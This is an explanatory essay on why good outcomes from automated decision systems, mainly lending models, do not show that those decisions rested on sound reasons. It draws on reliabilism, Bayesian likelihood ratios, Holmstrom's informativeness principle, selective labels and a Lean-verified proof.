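# Outcome feedback and the validity of the reasons behind automated decisions

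## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An automated decision system is software that takes in facts about a case and returns a decision. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, colleges to choose among applicants, and courts to estimate who will offend again. People tend to judge these systems by their outcomes, meaning what happened after the decision, such as whether the borrower repaid or the student graduated. Many people conclude from a good outcome that the system decided for good reasons, but it is not obvious when that conclusion follows.

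Suppose a lender runs 1,000 loan applications through a model. The model approves 600, and 570 of those borrowers repay. The lender says this 95% repayment rate proves the model's reasons are good.

### Three claims behind one percentage

The lender is making three claims. The first is that approving a particular person's loan turned out well. This is true for 570 loans and false for 30, and anyone with the payment ledger can check it without knowing anything about the model.

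The lender also claims that the system tends to decide well. All 600 loans together are evidence for this. If they are independent, chance alone would rarely shift the repayment rate by more than about two percentage points. But the lender needs to compare that rate with the rate among applicants chosen at random. If 95 in every 100 applicants would have repaid anyway, lending to a random 600 would have produced much the same result. The lender also needs a reason to expect next year's applicants to resemble this year's.

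The remaining claim is about the basis of the decisions, meaning the evidence, rule, authority and inner workings that produced them. A basis is sound if it supports the decision given what the lender knew at the time, whatever happened later. Two models could in principle approve the same 600 people, and the lender would report the same 95%, even if one model relied on incomes and payment histories and the other on the brand of phone people applied from.

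The rate may still be evidence about the basis. If 400 of the 1,000 applicants would default, a model with an absurd basis would hardly ever choose 600 applicants of whom 570 would repay. A lender could also ask why the basis should matter once the system has a long run of good results. The dispute is therefore about both how much a record of outcomes reveals about a basis and how much the basis matters when the record is good.

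US bank supervisors separate the claim about the system's tendency from the claim about its basis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a non-binding document issued with two other agencies and meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, treats "conceptual soundness" and "outcomes analysis" as separate parts of model validation. To check conceptual soundness, a bank examines the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and construction. For outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what then happened. The separation is incomplete, because the guidance says outcomes analysis can help assess expert judgement where a model's design relies heavily on it. This amounts to using outcomes as evidence about a basis.

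### Sound and unsound bases, good and bad outcomes

A sound basis and a good outcome can each occur without the other. The statistician Mark Otto names the four combinations of basis and outcome in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in the American Statistical Association's magazine, Amstat News. The table uses his names, with the imaginary lender's loans as examples.

| | The borrower repays | The borrower defaults |
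|---|---|---|
| Sound basis | "Deserved win": a nurse with a verified salary, small debts and ten years of payments on time borrows $8,000 and pays it back. | "Bad beat": another nurse has an equally strong file. Four months later her hospital closes and she cannot pay. |
| Unsound basis | "Dumb luck": the software attaches a stranger's clean payment history to the file of a man with three recent defaults. The model approves him, an aunt leaves him money, and he repays. | "Just deserts": the same mix-up wins approval for another man with three recent defaults. He defaults again. |

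The two men's cases show why "what the lender knew" has to cover more than the model's inputs. Approval looked right on those inputs, but the lender had the correct histories in its own files and did not use them.

Otto observes that most people read such a table by column, sorting decisions by how they turned out, while a decision analyst reads it by row. Psychologists call sorting by outcome "outcome bias" when the outcome adds nothing relevant to what the person judging the decision already knows. Otto thinks dumb luck is the most damaging of the four, because the decision is rewarded before anyone notices its flaw.

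Otto draws a comparison with two ways of fitting a line to data that arrive over time. A forecast uses only the data up to the present, while a smoothed estimate also uses the data that came later. When the series suddenly jumps, even a well-built forecast lags behind for a few periods, but the smoothed estimate follows the jump as though it had been expected. The hospital's closure was such a jump, so blaming the lender for the second nurse's default means judging a forecast against an estimate made with later data.

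There is more than one account of what a good decision requires. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport executives, lists four marks of a good decision: it fits the facts, it fits the values of the person or organisation making it, it is practical, and it leaves room to change course when new information comes in. Not all of these concern the decision's basis. A loan approval that arrives a week after the house has gone to another buyer fails on practicality, even if its basis was sound.

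The guide reports that some writers on management call outcomes irrelevant to the quality of a decision. It also borrows an argument from poker, where the right play is the one with the highest chance of winning, even if that chance is only 51%, because a player who sticks to such plays comes out ahead over many hands. This argument supports those writers less than it seems to, because the case for the method still depends on outcomes over many hands, even though the outcome of one hand is not a test of it.

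### What a basis consists of

In any one of the 600 approvals, the evidence is the information the model received about the applicant, together with its source, such as a salary figure from a payroll service or a report from a credit bureau. The rule turns the model's prediction into a decision, for instance by approving anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 90%. The authority is the permission to apply the rule, such as a credit policy that allows automatic approval up to $10,000 and sends larger loans to a loan officer. The inner working is how the model got from the evidence to the prediction. A model may receive both salary and postcode but base its prediction almost entirely on the postcode, which a list of its inputs would not reveal.

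Each part can fail even when the others are sound. The payroll figure may be forged. The software may approve a $15,000 loan that should have been referred to a loan officer, even though the prediction was accurate and the borrower repays. The Federal Reserve guidance allows for such cases when it warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

Stated reasons are the account that a system or its operator gives of the basis for a decision, and they may be false. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the federal rule on credit notices, requires that the reasons a lender gives for a refusal "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The July instalment of ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent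 resident with a strong credit score, a stable job and enough income, because it could not establish that the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The answer was no, because the applicant's income was sufficient and the doubt was about whether it would continue. The refusal may have been entirely justified, even though that stated reason would have been inaccurate.

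A notice can also accurately report an unsound reason. The CFPB comment requires a lender to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car if the scoring system relied on it, even if its connection to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. Such a notice correctly identifies what the system relied on, but doesn't establish whether the car's age was a sound basis for the decision.

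Stated reasons can also come from a different calculation than the one that produced the decision. The comment allows several methods for choosing which factors to report. A lender may report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose a scorecard gives a refused applicant 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. People who only just passed average 24 and 20, so length of residence shows the larger shortfall. All applicants average 35 and 22, so income shows the larger shortfall under the second method. The main reason reported therefore depends on the comparison group, even though the decision and its basis are the same. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

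These duties apply to refusals and other adverse decisions. A lender can tell an applicant of an approval simply by handing over the money. The law therefore requires the imaginary lender to state reasons only in the 400 cases where no repayment can follow, and not in the 600 cases its 95% figure is based on.

### From application to retraining

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline of an automated decision and where the decision's effects feed back into the pipeline. With logging and review added, the lender's version is as follows.

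1. The lender collects measurable facts about the applicant. Outcomes of earlier loans are already among them, since a credit score rises when a borrower repays and falls after a default.
2. The model turns those facts into a predicted chance of repayment. A learning algorithm fitted the model to past loans, so the outcomes of those loans shaped it.
3. A rule, usually a simple threshold, turns the prediction into a decision. Staff may have chosen the threshold after looking at past default rates.
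4. The software writes a decision record, the stored account of this one decision. If it does so when the decision is taken, the loan's own outcome cannot be in the record, because there is no outcome yet.
5. Months or years later the borrower repays or defaults, and the lender adds the result to the file. The decision may have influenced that result, as when a high interest rate makes default more likely. If somebody now rewrites the recorded reasons to fit what happened, the outcome has entered the account of the basis.
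6. The lender compares predictions with results across many loans and decides whether to keep, adjust or replace the model.
7. The lender retrains the model on the new results. As Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, explain, lenders build and test scoring models on accepted applicants because nobody sees whether the refused ones would have repaid, a gap known as selective labels.

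Repayment is a measurement, and Pagan and colleagues treat outcomes, like the facts on the application form, as imperfect proxies for what the decision-maker cares about. For example, a borrower who met the last six instalments by borrowing elsewhere still counts among the 570.

Outcome feedback is any use of outcomes to judge, retrain or reward the system that produced them, or to rewrite its documentation. The term predates banks' use of machine learning. Psychologists used it for what a person learns from seeing how a judgement turned out. Robin Hogarth and colleagues wrote in *Learning from Feedback* (1991) that researchers had long recognised such feedback as ambiguous and sometimes misleading.

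Post-hoc validation is a narrower term that means judging a system after deployment by the outcomes of its decisions. It differs from the validation banks generally do before they first use a model, which may include tests on old loans whose outcomes are known. Methods for post-hoc validation are still unsettled outside banking. The US standards institute (NIST, 2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review about monitoring AI systems after deployment and found repeated calls for more guidance on how to do it.

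A decision record is most useful to a later investigator if it preserves the decision's provenance, meaning the inputs, sources, rule, authority, versions and times behind it. *PROV-Overview* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, defines provenance more generally as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to assess its quality or trustworthiness. For an approved loan, the record might include the salary figure, the minute at which the payroll service supplied it, the model version, the threshold in force that day and the policy that permitted automatic approval.

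Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, extend the idea. They propose tracing a decision back to design choices, such as where the training data came from, and forward to its effects on other systems. They are concerned with chains of systems under different owners. If a credit bureau computes a score from a bank's faulty data and a lender's model then uses that score, the input recorded in the lender's log may look normal.

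### Language-model agents

The lender's model only turns a fixed set of facts into a number. Other automated decisions come from language-model agents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools, such as a search engine, a database or an email account, and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal and writes an action, other software carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next action. This continues until the agent finishes or something stops it.

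Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) separates systems into those that score borrowers, those that draft text, and agents, and notes that one vendor's product may combine all three. It says agents raise further questions about what they are authorized to do, what they can access, when they must stop and how their actions are logged. The Federal Reserve guidance does not cover agents and leaves each bank's risk management to choose the controls for them.

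An agent working for the lender might fetch an applicant's pay slips, query the credit bureau, apply the credit policy and draft a memo recommending approval. Its evidence is what it opened and read, and its authority comes from its instructions and permissions. The outcome could be whether the loan is repaid, or something known much sooner, such as whether the finished file passes an automatic check. Developers can also use such a check in training as an outcome reward, a signal that depends only on whether the final result is correct. The stated reasons include the memo and any commentary the agent writes as it works, even if that commentary reads like a transcript of its thinking.

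## Arguments from philosophy and probability

Suppose the lender can show that its approved borrowers repay more often than randomly chosen applicants would. It might then say that the basis for its model's decisions doesn't matter to it, because it cares only about results. Philosophers have defended similar positions, known as reliabilism, for almost fifty years.

### Reliability as justification

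In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight and clear memory are such processes, but wishful thinking is not. The believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable or how it works. A child who sees a dog in the garden is justified in believing that a dog is there, even if she knows nothing about optics. A lucky guess remains unjustified after it turns out to be true, because guessing does not tend to produce true beliefs.

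Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the theory to AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), under the name computational reliabilism. They argue, for example, that a doctor is justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose recommended by a reliable system, even if nobody can follow the calculation behind it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes their comment that the theory "makes no attempts to solve" a system's opacity.

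In computational reliabilism, reliability means more than a high score. In later work Durán also counts how people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm, and whether expert knowledge supports it. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates faces for criminality. It might do well on a technical test, but it would still fail Durán's standard because experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality, which is already a judgement about what the program bases its ratings on. So a lender cannot appeal to computational reliabilism with only a repayment rate. It would also have to show that the brand of an applicant's phone could indicate whether she will repay.

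Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) argues that there is no reason to hold AI to a higher standard of explanation than doctors, who often use treatments without knowing why they work and explain their own decisions imperfectly. Insisting on explanations can also harm patients. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because staff can understand it, some diseases will go undiagnosed and some patients will undergo unnecessary tests. London limits the argument to fields where the underlying causes are poorly understood.

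Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use paracetamol to make a similar point. People have relied on it for decades, although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. In their view, people trust such drugs because of their clinical trials and the standing of the institutions that approve them.

The comparison with drugs is a good argument for trials but a weaker one for track records. In a controlled trial, researchers compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. The lender's track record has no such comparison group. It is more like a drug company's long list of customers whose headaches went away, since most headaches go away without treatment.

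A doctor who prescribes paracetamol may not know how the drug works, but she knows why she chose it. When an opaque model makes the decision, how the decision was reached is unknown. A defender of London could answer that the doctor now bases her decision on the model's tested accuracy, as she used to base it on the drug's trial results. This seems right when a doctor weighs the model's advice with everything else she knows about the patient, but it is less convincing for the lender's 600 approvals, which no person weighed.

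### Luck, and the choice of process

A person can have good reasons for a belief but hold it for other reasons. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. For example, a loan officer might have a file showing ten years of on-time payments but approve the loan because the applicant went to his old school. The file supports the decision, but he did not base the decision on it. On Goldman's theory, the decision is unjustified because loyalty to one's school is not a reliable way of picking borrowers. A reliabilist therefore has to consider the basis too, at least to identify which process produced the belief. The basis is entirely irrelevant only on a cruder view, on which good results justify whatever produced them.

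A belief can also be true by luck when the reasons for it are good. Edmund Gettier's paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes a man, Smith, who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was true and he had good reason for it, but most philosophers agree that he did not know it.

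The same thing can happen to the lender. A payroll service that is nearly always right reports that an applicant earns $4,000 a month at a warehouse. The figure is a week old, and the warehouse has since let him go. Yesterday, by coincidence, he started another job at the same pay. The model approves him and he repays. In Otto's table this counts as a deserved win. But the warehouse salary had nothing to do with the repayment, so correctly classing a loan as a deserved win doesn't show that it was repaid for the reason on file.

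A reliabilist can reply that such coincidences are rare when the process is reliable and hardly matter over 600 loans. That is a fair answer for a lender who only wants to know how the whole portfolio will do, but it doesn't help an investigator who has to find out what happened in one case.

Laurence BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) argues that reliability is not enough to justify a belief, even when luck plays no part. BonJour imagines Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his own power. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks the belief is irrational however reliable the power is, because Norman himself has no reason to think it true. The lender is better placed than Norman because it has a ledger of the model's past results. But the ledger helps only as evidence, so the lender still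 has to work out what it is evidence of.

One difficulty for reliabilism is that every decision comes from many processes at once, some described broadly and some narrowly, and they differ in reliability. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed this point in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Suppose that 540 of the lender's 600 borrowers are employees, of whom 528 repay, and 60 are self-employed, of whom 42 repay. The model's success rate is 95% overall, about 98% for employees and 70% for the self-employed. A self-employed applicant's approval came from both "the model" and "the model applied to self-employed people". If the lender keeps narrowing the description, it reaches "the model applied to this application", whose success rate can only be 100% or 0%.

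Statisticians face the same choice whenever they apply a rate to a single case. Hans Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949) advises using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is sensible, but the lender still needs some idea of which features matter before it can divide up its borrowers. Juan Comesaña's *A Well-Founded Solution to the Generality Problem* (2006) offers reliabilists a more principled answer, which is that the relevant process is forming the particular belief on the basis of the particular evidence. If Comesaña is right, the lender must know what a decision was based on before it can tell which reliability figure applies.

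### Reasons for people who care only about outcomes

Someone who cares only about results may still want to know the basis for a decision, because a success rate is an average. Suppose a system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and 80 of those errors are among the 100 files that contain an out-of-date salary. A loan officer who notices an old salary figure should put the chance that the system is right at 20%, not 99%. She can do this only if she can see which figure the system used and when it was collected.

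Buijsman similarly argues that reliabilists should want explanations by their own standards. In high-risk uses, people usually make the final decision with the system's advice, so an accurate system leads to accurate decisions only if they know when to follow it, and they often don't. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a group without the advice. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

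People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse and spent less time on the task than those whose system was 75% accurate.

These experiments are good evidence that people using an accurate system do not necessarily make equally accurate decisions. They do not support the claim that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman accepts that the explanations available today typically fall short. He proposes giving opaque systems a supporting role, so that the person who decides can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output.

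Buijsman also distinguishes whether a doctor is justified in believing a system's output, which Goldman's theory addresses, from whether it is right to use the system on people. Buijsman leaves the first question open, so even if a reliabilist is right that the doctor's belief is justified, using the system could still be wrong.

### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues agree that people can trust a system without understanding it, but they ask for more than reliability. They distinguish motivating reasons, which explain why someone acted, from normative reasons, which show that the act was right. The two often differ in statistical models because these models use proxies. A lender's model may refuse an applicant because of her postcode, when the refusal is right because her income is about to stop. Telling her about the postcode would not help her see whether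 the lender was right to refuse.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that current tools can reveal the basis for a complex model's decisions. LIME, a popular tool, fits a simple formula that approximates the model around a single applicant. Steve, a refused applicant, may get a formula in which his low income explains the refusal. Stacey, another applicant, would get a different formula, because a straight line can follow a curve near one point but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues regard the result as a rationalisation.

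They want a justification, meaning an ethically acceptable case for how a system distributes expected benefits and harms among people. They conclude that people can trust a system that is both reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works. To show that transparency alone is not enough, they imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the algorithm would trust it less because of this rule.

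But the example also supports transparency. Few patients drive red sports cars, so a hospital could look at outcomes for years without noticing the rule, while someone who could read the algorithm would find it quickly.

Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to an appeal court. An appeal judge generally takes the facts as the trial court found them, then asks whether that court made legal errors and whether its stated reasons are sound. She doesn't investigate the trial judge's real motives. The comparison works less well if a second program writes the justification after the model has decided, because a trial judge writes the opinion for his own decision, and the appeal court works from a factual record that nobody can add to afterwards.

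A program that writes justifications could also make an inconsistent model look principled. Suppose the model refuses an applicant whose debts take up 38% of her income and approves another at 41%. The program cites a limit of 36% in the first case and 43% in the second. Either limit is reasonable, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time will find nothing wrong. Defenders of justifiability can reply that regular audits comparing the files would expose the double standard without anyone looking inside the model. They can add that looking inside might not help, because a trained model may contain no such limit.

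That reply deals with the inconsistency but leaves open what to call such an account. It may be a good argument for the decision. But if the lender gives it to the applicant as the reason for the decision, it is a false stated reason, which the US rule on credit notices does not allow.

### How much a good outcome tells about the basis

Both sides use outcomes as evidence, and probability theory gives a way to measure how strong that evidence is. It is easiest to work with odds. If a basis is as likely to be sound as unsound, the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a good outcome changes the odds as follows:

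odds after = odds before × P(good | sound) / P(good | unsound)

P(good | sound) is the probability of a good outcome if the basis is sound, and P(good | unsound) is the probability if it is not. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Suppose decisions turn out well 90% of the time on a sound basis and 80% of the time on an unsound one. Each success multiplies the odds that the basis is sound by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Each failure multiplies them by 0.10/0.20, which halves them, so it takes about six successes to offset one failure.

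| Record of outcomes | Odds of a sound basis multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1 success | 1.125 |
| 1 failure | 0.5 |
| 20 successes in a row | about 10.5 |
| 57 successes and 6 failures | about 12.9 |
| 56 successes and 7 failures | about 5.7 |

After twenty successes in a row, someone who began at even odds would be about 91% sure of a sound basis, while someone who began at 10% would be only about 54% sure. Such a run is unusual, since even a sound basis produces one only about 12% of the time. In an ordinary record, about one in ten decisions made on a sound basis turns out badly. Each case then adds an average of 0.9 × ln 1.125 + 0.1 × ln 0.5, or about 0.037, to the logarithm of the odds. At that rate, it takes about 63 cases on average to add ln 10 (about 2.303), which corresponds to a tenfold increase in the odds. The last two rows of the table show how much the result still depends on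 a single loan.

The lender has far more than 63 cases. If a sound basis leads to repayment 95% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time, the lender's 570 repayments and 30 defaults multiply the odds in favor of the sound basis over that particular unsound one by more than 20,000.

But the calculation depends on how well a model with an unsound basis would have performed. If a model that relied on phone brands would also have picked borrowers who repay 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of loans would help to tell the two apart. The record also has limited value in less extreme cases. Suppose one in five of the unsound bases that the model might have would do exactly as well as a sound one. More data would eliminate the unsound bases that do badly, but not these. Any record would therefore be at least a fifth as probable on an unsound basis as on a sound one,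 so no record, however long, could multiply the odds in favor of a sound basis by more than five.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that the outcomes are independent given the basis. If a strong economy helped all kinds of borrowers repay, the 570 repayments are much weaker evidence than they look.

A few well-chosen cases can be better evidence of the basis for a model's decisions than a long record. For example, a model with a sound basis and one that relies on applicants' phones would treat applicants with expensive phones and no income differently. If the sound model gets such cases right 90% of the time and the phone-based model only 30% of the time, three correct decisions in a row multiply the odds in favor of the sound basis by 27. Models that perform alike in testing can still differ in use if the test did not contain such cases.

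### When judging by outcomes is rational

The same calculation helps explain when it makes sense to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, divide the relevant information into three kinds: what only the decision-maker knew, what only the person judging knows, and what both knew. The outcome can be a clue to what only the decision-maker knew. If a patient dies in surgery and a reviewer doesn't know how risky the operation looked beforehand, the death is some evidence that it looked risky. But if the reviewer already knows everything relevant that the surgeon knew, the death is no further evidence of the quality of the decision. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, the people judging had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had.

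People can also learn about similar future decisions from outcomes. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from a deck. A player who doesn't know the mix of red and black learns something about it from each card, but she learns nothing new if she knows that the deck is ordinary and puts each card back.

They add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them about what they knew. This matters for automated systems, whose operators write or commission the stated reasons. Outcomes may also be informative when a model is opaque, because a reviewer who has all the inputs still doesn't know how the model used them. It therefore makes more sense to judge a lender's model by its results when the lender can show less about how it works.

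Psychologists have disagreed about how far this defence goes. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on the subject for failing to show that people who judge by outcomes are making a mistake. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of the ordinary fallacy is reasoning that if it rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it rained. The version at issue here would be reasoning that sound decisions usually turn out well, and this one turned out well, so it was probably sound.

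If decisions with a sound basis turn out well 90% of the time and those without one 80% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a good outcome raises a 10% chance of a sound basis to about 11%. It is therefore rational to think slightly better of the decision, as Hershey and Baron's position requires, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that the decision was probably sound.

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an employer pays a worker whose effort the employer cannot see. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when it is worth adding another piece of information to a contract that already depends on the outcome. Write x for the outcome, y for the extra information and a for the worker's effort. The extra information is worthless if the joint probability of x and y, given a, can be split in this way:

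f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

Effort then appears only alongside the outcome, so once the employer knows the outcome, y gives no further information about effort. Holmstrom proved that in every other case, a contract that uses y can make both sides better off, however noisy y is, as long as y costs nothing to collect and use. This became known as the informativeness principle. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb restate it as follows: a signal has positive value if and only if it affects the likelihood ratio. This ratio compares levels of effort, whereas the lender's ratio compared kinds of basis.

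Holmstrom's proof relies on small changes in effort, a shortcut that is not always valid. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* avoids this shortcut and proves that a signal informative in a broader, "global" sense still has value in all but exceptional cases.

In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. If the owner can observe only when it breaks down, the best contract pays more the longer it runs. With the numbers Holmstrom chose, the repairman puts in half the effort he would if the owner could observe his effort and write it into the contract. If the machine can also fail because of a part he does not control, and the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays him more, for the same running time, when the fault was outside his control. Holmstrom also argues that farm workers should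 not take the blame when a natural disaster destroys the crop, since the loss is not evidence of how hard they worked.

For the lender, x is the repayment record and y could be the decision records. If two models with different bases can produce the same repayments, accurate decision records could reveal something that the repayments do not. Holmstrom's principle then implies that the decision records are worth having, but it does not establish how much they are worth or whether they would justify their cost.

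One way to save money is to investigate only when the outcome is bad enough. Holmstrom notes that this is common, and Baron and Hershey observe that governments rarely set up inquiries into policies that turned out well. Under this rule, the lender would never open the file of the man with three recent defaults who repaid because his aunt left him money. Holmstrom also considers checking at random, which would give the lender some chance of finding that file.

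An employer can sensibly pay for results without believing that they reveal effort. In Holmstrom's model, the employer can work out how hard a rational worker will try under a given contract, so the employer learns nothing about effort from a bad outcome. The employer still penalises bad outcomes because the worker would otherwise try less hard. Similarly, a lender can sensibly tie its model developer's pay to loan repayments without claiming that those repayments show the model's basis to be sound.

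### When the result is itself a chain of reasons

A repaid loan does not contain the reasons for granting it, whereas a mathematical proof consists of the reasons for believing a theorem. If every step of the proof is valid, the theorem holds, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks each logical step. No person could read it all, but a day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct.

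Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they confirmed:

1. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib is the right one. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the version in Mathlib and found that they matched.
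4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's checker accepted all 175,187 modules of the code, and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude was also used to find the proof, but whether the proof passes depends on the checking programs, which other people can run without Claude. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but the same bug is unlikely to appear in kernels that different people wrote in different languages. A mathematical proof that assumes set theory also shows that two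 of the checkers cannot accept an invalid argument.

By Bayes' rule, a good result is strong evidence of sound reasoning only if unsound reasoning is much less likely to produce it. An unsound loan decision still turns out well 80% or 90% of the time, whereas an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing all these programs. One pass is therefore stronger evidence than any run of repaid loans.

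The check shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant, which is why the first item on the list matters. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that the proof passed Lean's checks and that mathematicians are debating whether it answers the original question.

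Knowing that a proof is valid also tells us little about how someone found it. The same 17 million lines could have come from a deep understanding of prime numbers or from extensive trial and error. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The Lean and Mathlib communities, who had full confidence in the proof, wrote that they looked forward to other mathematicians helping to explain its new ideas.

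## Mathematical models of decisions that hide or change their own outcomes

A lender's decisions determine which loan outcomes it sees and can also change those outcomes, whereas a proof that passes Lean's checks is valid whatever people do with it afterwards. Anyone who applies Bayes' rule to the 570 repayments without allowing for the lender's influence treats the lender as if it only observed outcomes.

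### Outcomes that nobody sees

The lender knows how its 600 loans turned out, but not whether the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as:

Y = Z × Y*

Here Y* is 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not. Z is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 if it refuses, and Y is the repayment the lender sees. For a refused applicant, Y is 0 whatever Y* is, so the lender can't learn from Y whether the applicant would have repaid. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising this problem for machine learning. Courts face the same problem with bail. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), citing Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), explains that a court can observe whether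 a defendant fails to appear only if a judge released him.

A refusal is correct if the applicant would have defaulted. Suppose k of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. The lender then made 570 correct approvals and 400 − k correct refusals, so its share of correct decisions is (970 − k)/1,000. Since k could be anything from 0 to 400, the share is between 57% and 97%. The width of this range equals the share of applicants refused, here 40%, so more decisions at the same approval rate would not narrow it.

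The lender also needs k to know whether its model is worth having. A policy of approving everyone would have been right 570 + k times. The model makes more correct decisions than that only if k is below 200, and at exactly 200 both are right 77% of the time. The ledger looks the same either way. (A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan might still prefer the model when k is above 200.)

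Mild assumptions narrow the range only slightly. If refused applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones, k is at most 95% of 400, or 380. That raises the bottom of the range from 57% to 59%.

Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called "verification bias", which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* traces to Begg and Greenes (1983). Suppose 1,000 patients take a blood test, and 100 of them have the disease. The test is positive for 80 of those 100. Doctors then biopsy everyone who tested positive but only one in ten of those who tested negative. The biopsies find the 80 cases that the test caught and about 2 of the 20 that it missed. The test therefore seems to catch 80 of 82 cases, or 98%, when it actually catches 80%.

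The doctors can correct this by counting each biopsied patient with a negative test ten times, which gives 80 of 100. The correction assumes that the biopsied patients are typical of the others with the same test result, which statisticians call "missing at random". It also assumes "overlap", meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of a biopsy. If the doctors did no biopsies after negative tests, the test would seem to catch every case, and no weighting could reveal the ones it missed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that analysts can determine an algorithm's performance if both assumptions hold. When the person deciding sees things that the data do not include, the paper's results give only a range for that performance.

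The missing-at-random assumption is likely to fail when loan officers meet applicants. Suppose 200 applicants have identical files and an officer approves the 100 who seem more dependable. If 90 of them repay, the files don't show whether 90 or 50 of the other 100 would have repaid. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* criticises earlier methods for assuming that such hidden information has no effect.

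Software that decides only on recorded inputs avoids this difficulty, but a fixed threshold rules out overlap. If the lender's software refuses everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is below 90%, the lender never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. Human decisions can have this problem too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when experts find a case obvious and all refuse it, the data contain no outcomes for cases like it.

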